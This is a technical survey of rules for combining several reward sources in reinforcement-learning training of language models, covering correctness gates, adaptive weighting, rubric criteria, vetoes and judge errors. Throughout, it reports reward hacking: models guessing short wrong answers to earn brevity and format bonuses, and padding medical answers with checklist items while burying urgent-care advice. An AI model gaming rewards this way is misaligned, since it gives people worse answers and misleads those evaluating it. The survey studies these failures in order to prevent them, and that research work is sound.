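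The last column suggests another remedy, which is to remove the division by σ. A weight ratio of 0.1 to 0.9 should then be safe whenever ρ is above about 0.11. The experiments without this division used only equal weights, so they don't test this combination.

### Paying for extras only after correctness

The successful rule, trust-anchored gating, makes one source the anchor. If r_a is the anchor's score and r_k are the others, the aggregate reward is

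r_a × (1 + the sum of λ_k r_k) / (1 + the sum of λ_k)

where each λ_k sets how much an extra is worth. With one extra and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. These are half the values in Liu and colleagues' gated length reward, so after normalisation the two rules are the same. The new parts are the proof and the method for choosing the anchor.

By the second theorem, GRPO with correctness as the anchor drives the probability of solving to 1 from any starting policy, for any positive λ, provided ρ > 0 and η < 1. A short wrong answer receives a reward of 0, the lowest possible, so its advantage is never positive. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the average reward is now 0.505 for solving and 0.1 for guessing. From the same start as before, the probability of solving reaches 99% after 395 updates.

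The exact value of λ mattered little. When the researchers varied it from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model with the brevity reward, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

The gate's lead varied across other models. Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, reached an accuracy of 0.708 when trained on correctness alone. Adding a reward for brevity lowered this to 0.663 with the gate and 0.579 with the sum. When the extra reward came from the faulty source instead, the sum's accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044. On Llama 3.1 8B, where a short response meant under 128 tokens, the sum and the minimum kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, close to the gate's 0.627. That model had learned to reason within the limit instead of guessing. Correctness alone reached 0.766, so rewarding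 brevity lowered accuracy under every rule.

A collapse can also be hard to notice when accuracy starts low. Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the hard problems, reached 20.1% accuracy with correctness alone and 17.2% with the sum, although the model trained with the sum was only guessing.

### Choosing the anchor

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each source alone for 300 steps, then pick the source whose copy drifted least from the original model. They reason that the original model almost never takes a shortcut, such as always giving the same short answer, so learning one causes a large drift.

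The measure of drift is the KL divergence per token, calculated on text from the trained copy. If 5% of a copy's responses follow a new pattern, that change can add no more than about 0.05 to the divergence calculated on the original model's text, however strange the pattern is, because the original model hardly ever produces it. Calculated on the copy's own text, the divergence grows as the pattern becomes less likely under the original model. For the larger Qwen model, brevity caused a drift of 4.18 by this measure and correctness 1.01. Calculated on the original model's text, the figures were 0.15 and 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor.

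The method selected correctness as the anchor in every setting tested, but the reward that causes the least drift isn't necessarily the most important. If the original model often guesses and rarely solves, learning to guess may cause less drift than learning to solve. A source that gives every response the same score, such as a test the model never passes, would always become the anchor, because its advantages are all zero and so it causes no drift. Developers who already know that correctness comes first can skip the procedure and its extra training runs.

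The researchers acknowledge that the method needs a single primary source and that the theory covers only two pass-or-fail sources. All the auxiliary sources were synthetic, and some seem designed to be easy to exploit.

### When a gate discourages long correct answers

A gate stops wrong answers from earning the brevity bonus, but training with group normalisation can still discourage long correct answers. Suppose a fraction p of the answers in a group are correct, and a fraction q of those are short. If a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1, the average reward is p(1 + q)/2. A long correct answer then has a negative advantage when p(1 + q) is above 1.

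*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on Metis-1.6, analyses a reward with these values. An answer counts as short if it is no longer than the median correct answer in its group, so q is about one half and the threshold is p = 2/3. In a group of 16 with 12 correct answers, six short and six long, the average reward is 0.5625. The long correct answers earn less than this, so training makes them slightly less likely, even if they needed the extra steps. Because the median falls as correct answers get shorter, training keeps favouring shorter ones, whereas a fixed limit has no further effect once every correct answer meets it.

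The developers' fix sets the advantage of a correct answer to zero whenever it would otherwise be negative. Short correct answers still get a positive advantage, and wrong answers still get a negative one. They added the fix after their reasoning model had finished training and did not retrain the model.

*SmartThinker* (2026) raises the same objection to length rewards with a fixed coefficient, and proposes adjusting the reward to how difficult each question is for the current model. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that, across eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems, correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single length limit for all problems left about half of them without a useful training signal. Setting a separate limit for each problem, based on the lengths of its correct answers, reduced that share to about 1%.

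The same paper shows that a simple length penalty doesn't always cause a collapse. On AMC, a mathematics competition, the penalty shortened the model's reasoning by 5.9%, and accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.3%. This model was already accurate, which corresponds to a high ρ and a slow takeover in the three-action model.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the sum but adjust its weights during training. Their example of what can go wrong is the mathematics run described at the start, in which the summed reward rose while accuracy fell.

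The length reward in that run was at its maximum for any response up to 2,800 tokens, then fell linearly to 0 at the 3,000-token limit, so it didn't favor brevity among responses under 2,800 tokens. However, a response that hit the limit usually lost the format reward as well, because it never reached the closing tag. A long attempt at a hard problem therefore risked losing all three rewards, while a quick wrong answer would still get the length and format rewards.

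The method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), tracks a running mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i for each source, and the latest change Δ_i in the mean. It then multiplies three factors:

- **Shortfall:** softplus(k_s(μ̄ − μ_i)), where μ̄ is the average of the means. It is large for a source that scores below the others.
- **Volatility:** 1 + λσ_i/(μ_i + ε), which is large for a source whose scores vary a lot relative to their mean.
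- **Progress:** softplus(−k_p Δ_i), which is large for a source that is getting worse.

The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The weights are proportional to the products and have an average of 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.95, all three are nearly pass-or-fail, and none is changing. With the default settings of k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.73 and the others about 0.14 each. A wrong answer that passes the other two checks then earns 0.27, instead of the 2 it would earn if every weight were 1.

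The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The second and third adaptive methods come from earlier work.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
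| Higher for sources that are improving | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Higher for sources that score low | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |

The fixed sum had a higher equal-weight mean than AMRP, 75.35 against 66.75. Calling the fixed sum the failure here assumes that accuracy matters most. AMRP beats the fixed sum only when accuracy gets more than about 51% of the weight, and it beats the best earlier method only above about 73%, if format and length split the rest equally. Many developers would give accuracy that much weight for mathematics.

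Even so, training on the fixed sum didn't maximize that sum. Both earlier adaptive methods did better than fixed-sum training on all three averages, so their policies had a higher weighted sum whatever the weights.

The training algorithm also mattered. With fixed equal weights, average accuracy was 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO. AMRP raised these averages to 60.7%, 57.2% and 57.8%. A fixed sum that gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other sources reached 45.9% under GRPO. No run used accuracy alone or a gate, so the comparison can't show whether adaptive weights beat either simpler choice.

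In question answering with citations, AMRP improved both correctness and citation quality over fixed weights, so the judgement doesn't depend on the developer's priorities. With a Llama 8B model, average correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. The fixed sum had encouraged answers that cited relevant documents without answering the question. In one case, the answer in the documents was Rob Davies, but the model described the Department of Trade and Industry and never mentioned him. AMRP's gain was only about half a point when the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together.

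Most of these results come from single runs, and one of the mathematics benchmarks has only 30 distinct problems. Average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% depending on AMRP's settings, and the default settings gave the highest accuracy.

AMRP also treats the sources symmetrically. It helped accuracy because accuracy was lagging behind. In the brevity test, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's answers were correct 4.9% of the time and short 1.1%. With the default settings, AMRP's formula would at first give brevity about twice the weight of correctness.

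### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), mentioned at the start by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, is a practitioner's account of training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Correctness was an F1 score from 0 to 1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer. The reward was this score plus a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

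Around step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The replacement multiplies the other four terms by a smooth gate:

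reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

where σ is the sigmoid. The gate's value is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. If the bonus minus the penalties is 0.3, a completely wrong answer earns 0.3 under the linear sum and nothing under the gate, while a perfect answer earns 1.30 and 1.22. Verma prefers a smooth gate to a sharp threshold because an almost correct answer then still earns something for good search behaviour.

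The gate removes penalties from wrong answers too. If the bonus minus the penalties is −0.3, a wrong answer loses 0.3 under the sum and nothing under the gate. An agent that can't find the answer therefore has no incentive to stop searching.

The evidence for the gate is weaker than the collapse suggests. In a later comparison, the linear sum trained without collapsing but performed worse than the gated version, so the gate improved training but wasn't necessary to prevent collapse. Those runs also used a separate technique to keep the policy from becoming too predictable. Training on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making many useless searches, whereas correctness alone was the stable reference in Li and colleagues' experiments. Verma suggests that several different sources preserve some training signal after one saturates, but the runs meant to test the individual terms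 didn't finish, so they can't confirm this.

The final scores are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference. The gated agent ranked first among its versions in both evaluations.

A correctness gate also works only if the agent gets some answers right. If F1 is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate blocks the other rewards too, and the agent has nothing to learn from. This matches the second theorem's condition that ρ must be above 0. For such tasks, Verma recommends training on example solutions first, giving more partial credit or starting with easier problems.

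## Rubrics with many criteria

Many prompts, such as a medical question or a request for a short story, have no single answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use a rubric, a checklist of criteria for one prompt. A language model called the judge decides which criteria a response meets, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one reward. Each criterion is a separate source of reward, and one rubric can have 30.

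The usual rule is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it as

reward = (w_1 s_1 + ... + w_m s_m) / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to between 0 and 1

where s_i is 1 if criterion i holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes something to avoid has a negative weight.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The critical criterion, telling the parent to seek urgent care, has a weight of 5, and six easy criteria, such as mentioning fluids, have a weight of 1 each. A response that meets all the easy criteria but fails the critical one earns 6/11, or about 0.55, while a response that meets only the critical criterion earns 5/11, or about 0.45. The easy criteria together outweigh the critical one, even though the total never exceeds 1 and each easy criterion adds at most 1/11.

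The six easy criteria have more influence on training when they vary together. If all seven verdicts are independent and each criterion is met half the time, the critical one accounts for 25/31 of the reward's variance, or 81%. If the easy criteria are always met or missed together, as might happen when longer answers cover all of them, they account for 36/61, or 59%. If every response in a GRPO group fails the critical criterion, the advantages depend only on the easy ones, whatever weight the critical one has.

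### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this sum by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions and scoring it in two ways on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Training raised coverage, the score on each question's own detailed rubric, from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered appropriateness, the score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians, from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers also became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

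A language model judged both measures. In a separate check, it scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians' verdicts, compared with an average of 0.65 for physicians, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for them.

The paper also tested for the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore drop its key recommendation, name one more item and still receive a higher reward.

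### Gates, vetoes and groups

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label each criterion essential or additional. Scores run from 0 to 1, and their rule is

reward = m × (w_1 s_1 + ... + w_K s_K)

where m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise m is 1. A response can thus fall slightly short on one essential criterion, but not on two. Like the correctness gates in the last section, this one pays for extras only after the essentials.

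Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training. For each prompt, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer. If the response met a criterion by exploiting a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric asked only for "a script", and the model wrote Python code. The judge added a criterion that ruled out programming scripts. The reward is

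reward = (share of criteria met) × v_1 × ... × v_n

where v_j is 1 if the response satisfies veto j and 0 if it doesn't.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training. A group counts only if all its criteria hold, and its weight is the sum of theirs:

reward = (W_1 g_1 + ... + W_K g_K) / (W_1 + ... + W_K)

where g_k is 1 if everything in group k holds and 0 otherwise. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the group earns nothing.

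The table applies these rules to the fever example. The grouped version puts the critical criterion and two easy ones in one group, with a weight of 7, and the other four easy ones in a second group, with a weight of 4.

| Criteria met | Sum | Gate or veto on the critical criterion | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the critical one | 6/11 | 0 | 4/11 |
| Only the critical one | 5/11 | 5/11 | 0 |
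| The critical one and its two partners | 7/11 | 7/11 | 7/11 |

The gate and the veto give the same result here because there is one essential criterion and it either holds or fails. Under grouping, the critical criterion earns nothing unless the rest of its group is also met, but the lead of a response that completes the critical group over one that does everything else widens from 1/11 to 3/11. This result depends on how the generator sorts the criteria into groups. If the critical criterion had a group to itself and the six easy ones shared another, the first two rows would be the same as under the sum.

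Grouping also changes how much the policy gains from each improvement. Suppose the criteria hold independently, the critical one 5% of the time and each of its partners 90%. Under the sum, raising the critical criterion's pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.45 points to the expected reward, which is out of 100, and raising a partner's adds 0.09. With grouping, the same improvements add 0.52 and 0.03, because meeting a partner criterion adds reward only when the rest of the group holds.

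### Evidence for the gate and the veto

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions about images. Across 15 benchmarks, their method averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% with three different training sets, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for rewards that checked only the final answer. The model scored 73.5% before this training. The gains can't be attributed to the gate alone, because the method also changed how the judge works and rescaled the scores, and they did not test it with only the gate removed.

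The rescaling can make the gate stricter than it looks. If every response in a group does well on a criterion, the method stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a response scores 0.91 on each of two essential criteria, the lowest scores in its group, while another response scores 0.99 on both. Each 0.91 becomes 0.5 and counts as a partial result, and with two partial results the response earns 0 even though it is nearly correct.

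The evidence for the veto is more direct. Li, Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with added constraints and either enforced them as vetoes or averaged them with the other criteria. The veto raised the score from 3.4 to 5.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, and from 80.8 to 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following. Each run produced its own constraints during training, so the rubrics were not identical.

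### Holding the criteria fixed

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the most careful comparison of aggregation rules, because several of its runs leave the wording of every criterion unchanged. The table gives averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
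| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and slightly raised coverage. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness. The training prompts don't seem to have caused the loss either, since fine-tuning on example responses from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3.

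Giving each group of criteria partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score from the judge. The paper therefore doesn't claim that it is better to require every criterion to hold. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns its own fixed reward.

These runs also changed what the judge was asked, as well as the formula. The judge read each group of criteria and decided whether all of them held, so no run multiplied separate verdicts. A judge that gives one overall score can also account for faults that no criterion mentions. The benefit may therefore come partly from asking the judge a better question.

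The run with adjusted weights also doesn't rule out that weights can help. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of all criteria, and gave no weight to formatting and duplicates. If the original weights were equal, the critical criteria would still hold only about 38% of the positive weight. In the fever example, tripling the critical weight from 5 to 15 would be more than enough to outweigh the six easy criteria.

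On a different measure of appropriateness, training on the sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original wording recovered only 2.6 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't satisfy by naming a topic, so there was less of this kind of compensation to prevent.

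Even ProRubric left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. It still sums its groups' scores, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred ProRubric's in about two thirds of the decided cases, and the other preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

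### Equal weights with unequal influence

In the weighted sum at the start of this section, each verdict is yes or no. A judge can also give a continuous score, such as its probability of answering "yes", but then criteria with equal weights don't have equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the gap between its average scores for responses that satisfy it and responses that don't. With one judge, the gaps on a probability scale averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

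Suppose a judge scores responses on two equally weighted criteria, one clear and one vague. Satisfying the clear criterion raises its score from 0.05 to 0.95, a gap of 0.9, while satisfying the vague one raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, a gap of 0.2. A response that satisfies only the clear criterion averages (0.95 + 0.4)/2 = 0.675, and one that satisfies only the vague criterion averages (0.05 + 0.6)/2 = 0.325. The clear criterion has 4.5 times the influence on the average, despite the equal weights. If we add a second vague criterion with the same weight and gap, a response that satisfies both vague criteria still scores lower than one that satisfies only the clear one, because 0.2 + 0.2 is less than 0.9.

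An obvious remedy, rescaling each criterion so that unsatisfied responses average 0 and satisfied ones average 1, made the ranking of responses worse on two datasets when Fan and colleagues tried it with Mistral-7B as the judge. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of prompts for which the rewards put all the responses in the right order, by the number of criteria satisfied, fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

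Rescaling also magnifies errors. If the random errors in both criteria's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing the scores by their gaps of 0.9 and 0.2 raises it to 0.11 and 0.5. A small gap often means that the judge can barely distinguish responses that meet the criterion from those that don't, so it can be appropriate for that criterion to have little influence. Normalising noisy reward models separately has the same drawback.

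### Dual-centre clipping

Fan and colleagues' own method limits extreme scores instead of equalising the gaps. It uses the logarithm of the judge's probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability of "no", which has no bounds. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

- Pool the scores of all responses on all criteria, and sort them.
- Split the list into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that makes the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median as small as possible.
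- Clip every score to the range between the two medians, then average each response's scores.

Suppose three responses score (8, 10), (30, −10) and (−20, −12) on two criteria, where a positive score means that the criterion holds. The raw averages are 9, 10 and −16, so the second response ranks first although it satisfies only one criterion. The best split of the scores into two clusters puts −20, −12 and −10 in the low cluster, with median −12, and 8, 10 and 30 in the high cluster, with median 10. Clipping the scores to the range between these medians changes 30 to 10 and −20 to −12. The averages become 9, 0 and −12, so the first response, which satisfies both criteria, now ranks first.

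The table shows how often each method reproduced the full order with two judges.

| Scores averaged | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Order of responses on each criterion | 66.0% | 13.8% | 84.7% | 38.8% |
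| Dual-centre clipping | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Clipping came first in every column of the table, usually by a small margin. On a separate test set with the Qwen judge, raw scores did slightly better than clipping, at 81.6% against 81.0%. Replacing the Mistral judge with Qwen, a better judge, helped more than clipping did. It raised the accuracy of raw scores by 9.6 points on PointRubric and 22.1 on RubricHub-6, while the largest gain from clipping in the table was 5.1 points.

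The gain from clipping was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using the Qwen judge. The model's WritingBench score, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, to 48.5 with probabilities and to 52.2 with dual-centre clipping.

This method doesn't solve the problem in the fever example. The ranking tests count every satisfied criterion equally, so a response that fails only the critical criterion ranks far above one that passes only that criterion. Clipping helps the reward follow the number of satisfied criteria, but the developer still needs a suitable weight, gate or group when one criterion should outrank six others.

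### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

To measure wrong credits, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In about a third of the wrong credits, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In another third, the judge inferred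 something that the response never stated.

Changing the rule for combining criteria doesn't correct a wrongly credited criterion, because the rule still receives a 1 where it should receive a 0. It can only limit the effect on the reward. Grouping gives no reward for a wrongly credited criterion if the judge correctly fails the rest of the group. But grouping also turns several simple criteria into one compound criterion, the kind that judges often credit too easily. With a gate, if the judge wrongly passes an essential criterion, all the extras count toward the reward.

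A better remedy, which Yu and colleagues use for criteria with an exact answer, is to have the judge only copy out the response's answer, without seeing the correct one, and have a program compare the two. One test question asked which part of a power plant makes steam, and the response described a "main heat exchange vessel" without naming the boiler. An ordinary judge gave full credit, while the program found no answer to compare. Across responses designed to fool the judge, the rate of wrong credit fell from 21.2% to 18.0%.

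Mahmoud and colleagues studied missing criteria in the medical run with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

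If a rubric omits a criterion, no rule that uses only the verdicts can correct for the omission. Two responses with the same verdicts get the same reward, even if one is full of irrelevant material. Changing the aggregation rule can fix the problem when the rubric includes the important criterion and the judge scores it correctly, but other criteria make up for failing it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the decline to that fault, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise omissions. Another experiment in the first paper suggests that both contribute. Adding one criterion that required the response to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The gain is less surprising because the criterion is nearly the same as the test, but combining it with ProRubric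 worked better than either change alone.

### What a veto costs

A veto makes the reward depend heavily on a few verdicts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, the stronger judge rejected a criterion that the reference judges accepted in about 3% of all its medical verdicts. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria. If the reward is a sum of equally weighted criteria, a perfect response loses 5% of its reward on average. If five of the criteria are vetoes and the errors are independent, the response has a 23% chance of losing its entire reward.

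A badly chosen veto does more harm, because it applies the same mistake to every response. Li, Song and colleagues warn about this, and their results are consistent with the warning. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when the judge had the reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. The model trained without reference answers scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 of the model trained on the original rubric with no added constraints. Some of that loss may come from badly rewritten criteria rather than the vetoes.

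Vetoes also produce ties. If each response has a 10% chance of passing the critical criterion, all eight responses in a group fail it 43% of the time. Every reward is then 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, much as near-zero scores hid progress in the plasma controllers. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing group of criteria, about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses had identical rewards. Appropriateness was the same as with several groups of criteria, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

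A developer could break the ties by giving responses that fail the critical criterion a small reward for passing the easy ones. In the fever example, multiplying the reward of those responses by 0.4 would give them at most 0.22, below the 0.45 for passing only the critical criterion. But GRPO's normalisation cancels the 0.4 whenever every response in a group fails the critical criterion, just as it cancelled the weight on a small bonus, so the developer would also have to change the normalisation.
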